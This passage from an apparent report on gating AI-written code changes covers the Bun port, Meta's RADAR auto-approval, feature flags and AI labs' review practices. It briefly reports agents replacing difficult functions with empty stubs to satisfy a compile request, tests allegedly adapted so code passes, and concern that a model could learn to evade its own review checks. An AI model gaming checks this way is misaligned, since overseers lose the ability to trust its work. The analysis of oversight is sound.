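Gubitosa recommends recording who approved each exception, why, what it covers, when it expires, what safeguard replaces the rule, and who is responsible for following up. Counting exceptions is also useful. If a team grants them for a third of its large changes, either the size measure includes too much text that nobody needs to read, or people are using exceptions to avoid review.

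### The Bun port

The port of Bun, a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, is an extreme example of a legitimate large change. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to port its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project's success.

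The pull request added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, the fastest rate Smart Bear recommends, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read them.

Sumner relied heavily on tests instead. Bun's existing tests don't depend on the language it is written in, so they could check whether the new version behaved like the old one. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once the tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, after confirming by hand that they were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics complained the project had adapted some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, because a test can be altered without being skipped or deleted.

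Other agents did most of the reviewing. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious faults, including one that would have freed the same block of memory twice. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty stubs, so he had to give the reviewers a new rule for rejecting such workarounds.

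Sumner read the translation guides, compared much of the new code with the old, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences. In his account, he doesn't mention another person reviewing the pull request before he merged it. Because he had instructed the agents himself, the gate described here would have counted the port as reviewed only by AI and held it.

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team had found and fixed 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, one line both checked a condition and registered a file for live updates. Zig always ran the whole line, but Rust removes such checks from the version that users install, so Bun stopped registering the file in that version but not in the one developers use for debugging. In another case, an agent left in a placeholder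 value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached that limit.

These faults got past the reviewing agents and the tests. The new version also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release, so the port may still have been worthwhile. But the 19 regressions were only those known before most users had the new version. The first stable release came on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026), 14 weeks after the merge. Between the merge and Sumner's July account, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and started continuously testing Bun's parsers with automatically generated input.

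Some people were using the port much earlier. Sumner says Claude Code had included it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased version number in his own copy. Separating the merge from the stable release therefore gave most Bun users more time than it gave Claude Code users.

Reports from after the stable release are harder to interpret. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced fixes for 166 issues in October, but that isn't a count of porting mistakes. *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026), a Japanese developer's migration log, lists four things that broke during an upgrade, including a settings file that the new version read more strictly. Such changes may have been deliberate, and Bun 1.4 contained many new features besides the port.

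Agents also kept changing Bun after the port. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical account by Piirainen, a Bun user, reports 15,800 commits from the project's main bot in the month before the stable release, compared with 790 from Sumner. Commit counts don't show how much of that code people read, but an exemption for the port shouldn't cover later work.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other teams could repeat the method if they have an engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite and a large budget. The Bun port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. A team that copies the method should also involve an independent reviewer, who could read the translation guide, a random sample of files, and the kinds of code that behave differently in the two languages. Those kinds of code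 caused most of the known regressions and amount to far less than a million lines.

### Emergency overrides

When a failure in production can't wait for a reviewer, an override lets the team release a change that the gate is holding. Often the team doesn't need one. If a bug lets customers download each other's orders, for example, the engineer on call can switch off the feature flag or reinstall the previous version, and neither step adds unreviewed code. An override makes sense when those options fail, such as when the old version can't read data that the new one has already saved.

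Only a few named people, normally the engineers on call, should be able to use the override, and no agent's account should have that right. A second person should confirm the override if anyone is available. Even someone who can't judge the code can confirm that there is an emergency.

The override should apply to one version of one change and expire within hours. It should skip only the wait for review. The tests should still run unless they would cause a dangerous delay. Gubitosa recommends testing bypass permissions along with the rest of the policy. That way, the team can find out before a failure if nobody can use them or if everyone can.

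The server should automatically record who used the override, who confirmed it, when and why, which version merged, and which conditions the gate skipped. Anyone who can use the override shouldn't be able to edit this record. Gubitosa warns that the review history on a Git hosting service is not by itself a tamper-proof record, so a team that needs one has to store a copy elsewhere.

A colleague who neither wrote the fix nor approved the override should read the fix on the next working day. Until someone has read it, its lines should count towards the running total. If nobody has read it after three days, the gate could hold further changes to that component, apart from other emergency fixes. The team should also look at how often people use overrides. One every few months is probably unavoidable, but several a week would suggest that developers are using them because they can't get a review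 in time.

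## Risk scores, automatic approval and staged release

Exemptions and overrides can release a safe change that a size limit has held, but they don't help with a small change that does great harm, because the limit never holds it. Some companies have decided that a gate should estimate how much harm a change could do and give little weight to its length.

### The case against counting lines

Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* compares two changes. The first is 12 lines long and alters an index on a database table with 50 million rows. An index lets the database find a row without searching the whole table. Some databases block new entries while they rebuild an index, and a badly chosen one can slow down every page that uses the table. The second adds 3,000 lines behind a feature flag. It doesn't touch stored data or anything that other teams' code depends on, and the company's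 own staff will try it first. Rootly rates the first change high risk and the second low. A 500-line limit would hold the second change and pass the first, unless the team had listed database changes as sensitive.

For two years, Rootly kept its pull requests to a couple of hundred lines. Then agents began writing most of its code, and they now account for more than 80 percent of its pull requests. Agents tend to produce a whole feature at once, from the database change to the web page. Rootly told its agents to split the work into a stack of small pull requests instead, but found the stacks harder to review. Each pull request referred to code that didn't yet exist in its base branch. A comment on the second pull request often depended on a decision in the fourth, so reviewers still had to understand the whole feature, but across five browser tabs instead of one.

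Better stacking might fix the missing code, because Rootly's agents may have split finished features in the wrong order. The other complaint is harder to answer, because a reviewer can't judge whether a new table has the right columns without knowing what the web page will show.

Rootly now labels every pull request as low, medium or high risk. An AI reviewer suggests how much attention each one needs, based on what users would see break if the change had a bug. The person who prompted the agent must explain in their own words what the change is for, and every pull request needs a plan for undoing it.

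The reasoning is good, but the evidence is weak. Rootly sells incident management software, as InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* points out, so it benefits when companies focus on what happens after a release. Rootly's post gives no incident or revert rates from before or after the switch. InfoQ adds that Rewind, a backup provider, has adopted the same model, but this doesn't show that the model works.

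The two examples differ in more than size. The 3,000 lines are low risk because a flag keeps them switched off, and they will all run once it is turned on. Under the cost rule, Rootly has shown that size is a poor guide to the loss from a failure, but size may still affect how likely a fault is and whether a reviewer will find it.

People and agents have a reason to label their own changes "low" risk, because higher labels slow them down. Rig Research's exemption for large pull requests ended up on ordinary features, and a label that authors choose may be misused in the same way. The gate can check some facts itself, such as whether a change alters the database or live settings, and raise the label when the author has set it too low.

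### Meta's risk score

Meta calculates risk from its own records of past failures. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong reason to automate. In one year, significant lines per change landed by a person rose by 105.9 percent, and changes per developer rose by 51 percent. The researchers attribute more than 80 percent of the increase to agents. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many significant lines as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, although the researchers don't say by how much.

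Meta's risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta developed it to let the safest changes land during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company used to block changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, with models trained on 855,282 changes, 1,981 of which had caused an incident. Experts at Meta had traced each incident to its cause, which is more reliable than guessing the cause from later bug fixes.

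The researchers then tested the models on 181,052 later changes and 305 incidents. A regression using about a dozen facts, including the size of the change, the history of its files and the author's experience, caught 27.9 percent of the incidents when it flagged the 10 percent of changes it scored as riskiest. A language model trained to read the code itself caught 42.3 percent when it flagged the same number.

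Adams and colleagues give a better example for the current score, in which flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. They use it to explain the score's purpose, not to report a test result. If two in every thousand changes cause an incident, the approximate rate at Meta according to Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, then 100,000 changes would include 200 that cause one.

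| | Changes | Changes that cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 80 | 0.089% |

A flagged change is about 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. The overall incident rate doesn't affect this ratio, which depends only on the two percentages:

> (0.60 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.40 ÷ 0.90) = 13.5

The same calculation gives 6.6 for the language model that Abreu and colleagues tested and 3.5 for their regression.

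Even in the better example, nearly 99 percent of flagged changes cause no incident, and 80 of the 200 incidents come from unflagged changes. A high score is therefore a good reason to ask for another reviewer, but not to refuse a change outright.

### How RADAR approves a change

Meta also uses low risk scores to find changes that can land without a human reviewer. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), puts every change through a series of checks and sends it to a person if it fails any of them.

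RADAR first sorts changes by author and source. The author is the person or automated account that submits the change, so an agent's work can count as human-authored if a developer submits it. Automated changes come from three kinds of source. A deterministic codemod is a program that makes the same fully specified edit wherever it applies, such as replacing one function call with another. An AI-generated codemod uses a language model to write each edit, so the results can vary. A runbook is a prepared prompt that an agent tool called RACER follows to do a routine job, such as removing unused code.

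The next check is eligibility. Engineers review a deterministic codemod once, and after that its edits can land without individual AI review or a risk score. A runbook qualifies only if its 60-day record shows no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and enough landed changes to judge. Each runbook also has a daily cap, set between 10 and 2,000 changes, to limit how many bad changes one faulty prompt can land. Human authors need a suitable role or a history of recent commits, and must belong to an on-call rotation so that somebody is available if the change breaks something.

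RADAR then excludes from automatic approval any changes to open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting. Meta also blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or work in sensitive areas. It excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter the testing system unsupervised. Human-authored changes are also checked against further lists of forbidden files and phrases, and a change that a reviewer has already rejected can't be resubmitted through RADAR.

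The risk score comes next. Meta expresses limits on this score as percentiles. A limit of P20, for example, admits only the 20 percent of changes with the lowest scores.

| Source | Risk limit | AI review of each change | Other main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | None | No | One-time approval of the codemod |
| AI-generated codemod | P20 | Yes | Approval of its configuration |
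| Runbook on the approved list | P50 | Yes | 60-day record and daily cap |
| Other runbook | P20 | Yes | 60-day record and daily cap |
| Human author | P5 | Yes | Suitable role and on-call rotation |

These are typical settings, and each part of the company can choose its own. Adams and colleagues say one organisation set its limit for automated changes so loosely that the risk score hardly matters, so it relies mainly on AI review.

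The AI reviewer reads the code and sorts every part of the change into categories. Safe categories include formatting, documentation, added tests and the removal of unused code. Any warning sign, such as a logic error, a security fault or a large structural change, disqualifies the change. To approve, the reviewer must also report confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often an approval at that level is wrong, so we can't read the 8 as a probability.

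Next comes deterministic validation, which uses checks that don't depend on a language model's assessment, such as automated builds and tests. An automated change that passes still waits for a set period before it lands, and anyone can reject it during that time. Adams and colleagues don't say how many people look at the changes during this period.

Human-authored changes go through two stages. A change that passes the first can land at once, and a person reviews it afterwards. If it also passes the stricter second stage, it needs no human review.

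Many of these changes have had only AI review, by the size gate's definition. Meta addresses this by choosing changes that need less judgment. The shop's 1,200-line spreadsheet feature would probably fail several of the checks, because it adds new behaviour and handles customers' data. RADAR could give the shop's reviewers more time for that feature by taking routine changes out of their queue, but it wouldn't replace the reviewers.

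### What RADAR's results show

RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and landed about 331,000, with as many as 25,000 reviews in a day. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. This is strong evidence that automatic approval can work at scale for selected changes. Adams and colleagues don't publish the underlying rates.

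The reported incident and revert rates look somewhat better than they should because the researchers divide by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it didn't land, some of which may never have reached production. If all the reverts and incidents came from the 331,000 landed changes, and the comparison group contains only landed changes, the incident rate would still be impressively low, at about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate would be a little over half the rate for other changes.

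Neither version shows that RADAR makes changes safer than human review does. RADAR picks changes with low risk scores, from sources with clean records, that do harmless kinds of work. Those changes would rarely have caused incidents no matter who reviewed them. Selection alone can produce a large difference in incident rates. In the 2024 tests, the half of changes that the best model rated riskier contained 88.5 percent of incidents, so the safer half had about one eighth the incident rate before anyone changed how it was reviewed. RADAR's other filters may account for much of the remaining difference.

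A fair test would take changes that had passed every check and send a random half to human reviewers. If RADAR's changes cause four incidents per 100,000, roughly what the published ratios imply, Meta would need about 600,000 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Reverts are more common, so a smaller trial could compare revert rates.

Meta also relaxed the limit on the risk score from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues report that the approval rate then reached 60.31 percent and that safety did not suffer. But they don't give the approval rate under the P25 limit, and they give only one revert ratio and one incident ratio for all 535,000 changes, so readers can't tell how much the approval rate rose or whether incidents became more common after the limit moved.

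Those totals could easily hide a real increase. Suppose the safest quarter of changes causes 2 incidents per 100,000 and the next quarter causes 10. Letting in both would triple the rate among admitted changes from 2 to 6, which is still far below Meta's overall rate of about 200. Before relaxing its own limit, a team needs to know how often the newly admitted changes fail. Meta's experience is still useful because it shows that a large company was willing to keep the looser limit after seeing its results.

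Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100 percent reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 70 percent, or that they took 330 percent longer, which would be about 77 percent. They also report a 35 percent reduction in the time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review, which is arithmetically possible. Simple changes probably closed faster before RADAR existed, so selection affects these comparisons as well.

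### Feature flags as a later gate

Rootly and Meta both accept that some faulty code will merge. Rootly limits the damage with feature flags. The team turns a new feature on for its own staff, then for a few customers, then for 10 percent and finally for everyone, watching for errors at each stage. If something breaks, the team turns the flag off, which is usually much faster than deploying a fix.

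Each stage can reveal only the faults that its users run into. Suppose the shop has 50,000 customers and the new feature fails for one in 2,000 of them. With 500 customers using it, the chance that at least one runs into the fault is about 22 percent. With 5,000, it is 92 percent. A team that moves to the next stage after an afternoon without failures may have learned very little, especially if few of the chosen customers have tried the feature.

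Flags also fail in some cases where the damage is greatest:

- **Data migrations.** Turning off a flag doesn't restore a column that the change has deleted or correct records that it has overwritten. Rootly says that changes to stored data still need a proper plan for undoing them.
- **Shared interfaces.** A new service may write to a table that another team's software reads. The new feature can look healthy in testing while the other team's reports go wrong, and the people watching the rollout may never see those reports.
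- **Security flaws.** If the shop's spreadsheet feature lets customers download each other's orders, it produces no error message. The rollout would look like a success until somebody noticed, and turning off the flag wouldn't recall the files already downloaded.
- **Code outside the flag.** Rootly gives the example of a flag that controls the normal path through the code but not the path that handles errors. In the shop's case, the flag might hide the download page while the date-formatting code that the agent moved into a shared file is already running on every invoice.

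The last of these is the easiest to check. With the flag off, the product should behave as it did before the merge. The team can run the existing tests with the flag off, and send the same requests to the old and new versions and compare the responses. If the responses differ, some of the change is already live, and the gate should treat it as live code.

A flag can also separate the two things that the size gate protects. The team could let a large change merge with its flag off once those checks pass, and set the flag system to keep it off for customers until an independent reviewer has read the change. This would suit features that are hard to split. The team would be misusing flags if it let dozens of unread features pile up and then turned them on together before a product launch.

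### How AI laboratories review their own code

Companies that build coding agents also use them heavily, so their practices are some of the earliest evidence of what happens when agents write most of the code. But these companies also sell the agents, and it is usually easier to tell what they say they do than how well it works.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product in five months without a person writing any of the code. Three engineers, later seven, had Codex produce about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex reviewed its own work, requested reviews from other agents, and revised the code until the agents approved it. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and the team kept "minimal blocking merge gates" because mistakes were easy to correct and waiting slowed the work too much.

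A million lines over 1,500 pull requests averages about 670 lines each, not counting lines that the agents later replaced. That average would have exceeded a 500-line limit, although a few very large changes could account for it. Instead of size limits, the team had automated checks that stopped code from depending on the wrong layer of the product. The team still spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until it gave that job to agents too.

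Lopopolo doesn't report how often changes failed. The product was a beta with hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, where a broken feature does much less harm than it would at a bank. He warns that the results depended on how the team had built its codebase and tools, and that other teams shouldn't expect them without a similar investment. He also says that so few blocking gates would be irresponsible where agents produce less code. But a high volume of code isn't enough to justify having few gates, because mistakes are easy to correct only when the failure can be undone.

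*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer checks every pull request at OpenAI. It comments on 36 percent of the pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex, and 46 percent of those comments lead to a code change. On human-written pull requests, 53 percent of its comments do. Code authors evidently find many of the comments useful, but these figures don't show how many faults the reviewer misses.

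The reviewer misses some bugs by design. Trębacz and colleagues found that developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so they trained theirs to comment only when the likely benefit outweighs the effort of checking the comment and the harm of a false alarm. That makes sense for a tool that advises people, but it makes silence a weak basis for automatic approval, because the reviewer may have detected a possible problem and omitted it as too uncertain. In their tests on known bugs, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than of those in human-written code. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and the researchers watch for signs that it is learning to avoid its own checks. They call over-reliance a serious risk.

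Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes the company's own practice. A group of agents reviews nearly every pull request, and a person decides whether to approve it. After the company introduced the tool, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. Its engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as wrong, but the true error rate may be higher, because a busy engineer may ignore a wrong finding instead of marking it. In one case, the AI reviewer caught a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a production service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

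A more useful measurement comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic ran its AI reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. That would be a real improvement, because the checks in place at the time had missed these bugs, but the other two thirds would still have reached customers. The analysis does not report how many false alarms the reviews would have raised. It also looks backward at known incidents, which is easier than deciding in advance which warnings matter.

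The available statements about Google describe policy. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports the company's claim that AI generates 75 percent of its new code and that human developers then review it. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai as saying the code is "approved by engineers". The approver could be the engineer who prompted the AI or a colleague, though Google's usual rules require a colleague. The 75 percent may also include autocomplete, so it isn't a count of agent-authored changes.

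| Company | Stated practice | Measured result | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, one product team | Human review is optional | About 1,500 pull requests merged in five months | Failures |
| OpenAI as a whole | AI reviews every pull request | 46% of comments on Codex's work lead to a code change | Faults missed |
| Anthropic | AI reviews nearly every pull request, and a person approves | AI review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents | False alarms in the same test |
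| Google | Engineers review and approve AI-generated code | None in these reports | Review quality and failures |

None of these accounts justifies dropping the rule that a large change can't be released on AI review alone. OpenAI's product team comes closest to working without that rule, but it published no failure rate.

### What size adds to a risk score

A team with a good risk score may not need line counts to predict failures. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tested this at Amazon Prime Video, using 149 commits that had caused incidents and 2,831 that hadn't. They scored their models by F1, which combines the share of risky commits a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

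| Information given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Amount of change only, such as lines and files changed | 0.565 |
| Structure of the changed files only, such as nesting and complexity | 0.809 |
| Everything, including coding style and type of change | 0.846 |
| Everything except the amount of change | 0.848 |

Removing the measures of the amount of change made no real difference, but the test probably understates the value of size. Kurup and colleagues averaged the line counts across the files in a commit, so 50 changed lines in each of 20 files could look the same as 50 lines in one. Their structural measures also include the length of each file. The sample of 149 risky commits is also small for judging 28 measures, some of which overlap.

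Meta's 2024 regression still included size, measured by the number of files and the number of changed lines relative to the length of the file. Liu and colleagues show that Meta's review tool also warns developers when a risky change has a larger number of substantial lines than 80 percent of changes, and advises them to make smaller changes. Developers can often divide a change, though they can't do much about a file's history of incidents.

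Size also helps predict whether a review will work. At Salesforce, AI tools increased the volume of code by about 30 percent, and pull requests regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or even fell, and conclude that reviewers were no longer really engaging with them. They don't publish the times, and some of the largest pull requests may have contained generated files that need little reading. Still, if a reviewer spends no more time on a 3,000-line change than on a 1,000-line one, approval of the larger change deserves less trust, whatever its risk score.

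Pointing reviewers to the riskiest lines can reduce this problem. Liu and colleagues highlighted the two blocks of each change that Meta's model had given the most weight. Reviewers would have had to read about 26 percent of the changed lines, and the highlights covered the lines that caused the incident 54 percent of the time. For a 1,200-line change, reviewers would read about 315 lines and still miss the cause nearly half the time, so the highlights are a sensible place to start, but reading only those lines is risky.

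Anthropic's figures also give a reason not to assume that code is safer because it comes in a small change. Its AI reviewer found issues in 84 percent of pull requests over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5, and in 31 percent of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. It therefore found at most 7.5 issues per thousand lines in the large pull requests and at least 10 in the small ones. The small ones had fewer issues because they had fewer lines.

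A team with both signals can use the risk score to decide whether a change needs attention, and size to decide what kind:

| Risk score | Up to 500 lines to read | More than 500 lines to read |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Merge, and read a sample afterwards | Merge with the flag off, and require independent review before customers can use it |
| High | Independent review before merging | Separate the risky part if possible, then require independent review and a second check |

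The cell for large, low-risk changes is more lenient than the earlier policy, which would hold such a change before the merge. A team should use the more lenient rule only after checking the risk score against its own incidents, and only for code that a flag fully covers.

Most teams have too few incidents to do that yet. A team that merges 200 changes a month and has Meta's incident rate of two in a thousand will see about five incidents a year. Meta trained its 2024 models on nearly 2,000. A small team could use a model trained elsewhere, but it would need years of its own incidents to check whether the scores were right. Until then, it can list its sensitive code by hand and count changed lines.

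## What holding changes costs and what it prevents

Every hold takes up a colleague's time and delays the author, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough damage. None of the research described so far tests this directly by holding some large changes, letting similar ones through and comparing the results. The best available evidence comes from places where review declined as the volume of code grew.

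### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools with no spending limit. He et al. studied the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other trends, the researchers compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. They estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, but the figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start.

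Pull requests also became larger. The median grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with at least 500 lines rose from 10 to 14 percent for the average developer. Since the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, it had roughly four times as many large ones. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of large changes per reviewer nearly tripled. A 500-line limit that seemed manageable in early 2025 could have overwhelmed the same team with reviews a year later.

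For pull requests of all sizes, the load per reviewer doubled. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a commented human review fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI review went from 19 to 84 percent. Those percentages understate the change because the total more than tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the figures imply roughly these numbers:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
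|---|---|---|
| With written comments | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but nine times as many as before were merged or closed without any human review. As volume rose, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, though they may have had time for more. The number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

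Changes that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for the number of lines and files. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision, so the extra time seems to have gone into reading and discussion. The AI-authored changes may also have involved harder tasks, which would have slowed review whoever wrote the code.

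At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure later fell because the company sent fewer changes through careful review. Among pull requests with a commented human review, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth. Near the end of the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

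### What stable revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, though it should have risen if this loss of human review had let through many obviously broken changes. The merge rate also changed little, from 91 to 85 percent, but it is a weak measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient.

He et al. also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-labelled changes more often. Within a week of merging one, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after merging another kind of change. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which a fault in the earlier change wouldn't explain. After the researchers adjusted for this higher overall activity, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

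These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They also count against requiring human review of every change, since the company stopped requiring it for about a third of its pull requests without a visible rise in reverts. They are much weaker evidence about large changes, because the researchers don't report failures by size or compare changes with and without human review.

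The revert figures also don't show which changes needed undoing, only how many pull requests undid earlier work. In the researchers' model, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. Reverts therefore became a smaller share of pull requests, but on-call engineers still had more of them to deal with.

Serious failures could also have increased without noticeably changing these rates. At Meta, about two changes in a thousand cause an incident. If that doubled, the extra two per thousand would be hard to see among ordinary reverts. A missing permission check in the online shop's spreadsheet feature might go unnoticed for a year, and nobody would revert the change until they found the fault. Code that is hard to understand wouldn't show up either, because the difficulty comes later, when somebody has to change it.

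The company may also have applied its label more often to safer changes, which He and colleagues couldn't rule out because they couldn't see how it was applied. Meta's low incident rate for changes reviewed by RADAR has the same weakness.

### Fixes after the merge

*Who Finishes the Job?* traces faults to particular changes more directly. The researchers followed merged agent pull requests in public projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. For each one, they looked for a bug fix that merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files, ignoring boilerplate. They then used a language model to classify whether the later change corrected the earlier one. A researcher checked 60 of the fixes the model had accepted and found that 54 were genuine.

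Of the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9 percent were followed by a possible fix, but only 4.5 percent by a verified one. *Does Order Matter?* therefore probably exaggerates failures several times over, because it counted every later bug fix in the same file. The 30-day figures, however, undercount failures because they miss slower repairs and fixes made in other files.

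Over the same period, 3.7 percent of agents' merges and 2.3 percent of people's needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, so it doesn't show that agents write worse code when given the same task.

Within a project, the researchers found that more review did not go with fewer fixes, even after they adjusted for the number of files changed. The odds of needing a fix were about 2.4 times as high for a pull request with nine recorded reviews or comments as for one with none. The time a pull request spent under review made no significant difference.

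When the researchers pooled all the projects without that adjustment, the result reversed, and merges that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. The pooled comparison mixes projects with very different habits. Codex, for example, had the highest rate of verified fixes among the five agents, at 5.5 percent, and many of its pull requests in public projects merge within a minute. Some of those faults could have come from lax review or from the kind of project that uses Codex.

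Within a project, reviewers probably comment most on changes that already look troublesome. A pull request with 19 commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix as one with a single commit, which fits this explanation. A long discussion may therefore indicate a difficult change, even if the discussion removed some of its faults. We can't tell from either comparison how many fixes a gate would prevent.

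We can still estimate how many reviews it takes to prevent one fix. If *p* is the share of held changes that would need a fix and *d* is the share of those faults that reviewers catch, then

> reviews per prevented fix = 1 ÷ (*p* × *d*)

With the study's 4.5 percent and an assumed *d* of one half, the formula gives 44 reviews per prevented fix, or 22 hours if each review takes half an hour. That time is well spent if the fault would have exposed customers' orders, but not if an agent can correct it in minutes, and the same agent did write about 70 percent of the verified fixes. At Meta's average incident rate, the formula gives 1,000 reviews per prevented incident. A gate is therefore hard to justify unless the changes it holds are much riskier than average or a failure would be very expensive, as the cost rule also implies.

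Surveys from companies that sell tools for reviewing or measuring code can't replace this kind of tracing. The sponsored survey of 377 engineers and managers, for instance, recorded what people said about their organisations' habits and didn't count failures. Its sponsor also sells a remedy for the problem the survey covered. Such surveys can suggest what to measure, but they are a poor basis for setting a limit.

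### The dispute over Amazon's sign-off rule

Companies sometimes tighten their rules after a failure without waiting for this kind of evidence. In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents within a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report about an internal document prepared for a meeting on the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the previous year, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

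The Financial Times also reported that, under a new rule, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change, according to The Decoder's summary, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Fortune (2026) also reports that Amazon denies that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off.

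The public record doesn't settle the disagreement. Amazon knows what caused its outages, but it has an interest in defending AI tools that it wants its engineers to use. The deleted line is evidence that somebody at Amazon suspected AI-assisted changes, but an early draft can be wrong, so it doesn't show that agent-authored code took the site down. CNBC reported, and Roytburg relays, that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established and promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the shop. He could have meant more scrutiny but not a sign-off rule.

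NDTV later relayed a Business Insider report of a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon. The reset covers 335 systems whose failure directly affects shoppers, and engineers must document each change to them and get two reviews before deployment. The report is consistent with Amazon's denial, which concerned engineers who use AI tools, because the reported reset applies to everyone who changes those systems.

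In a separate statement about an outage at its cloud computing business, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and said the same could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The company introduced mandatory peer review for access to production.

| Rule | What triggers it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Senior sign-off | An AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer | Reported in the press, denied by Amazon |
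| 90-day reset | Any change to one of 335 critical systems | Reported in the press from internal documents |
| Peer review for production access | A request for access to production | Stated by Amazon |

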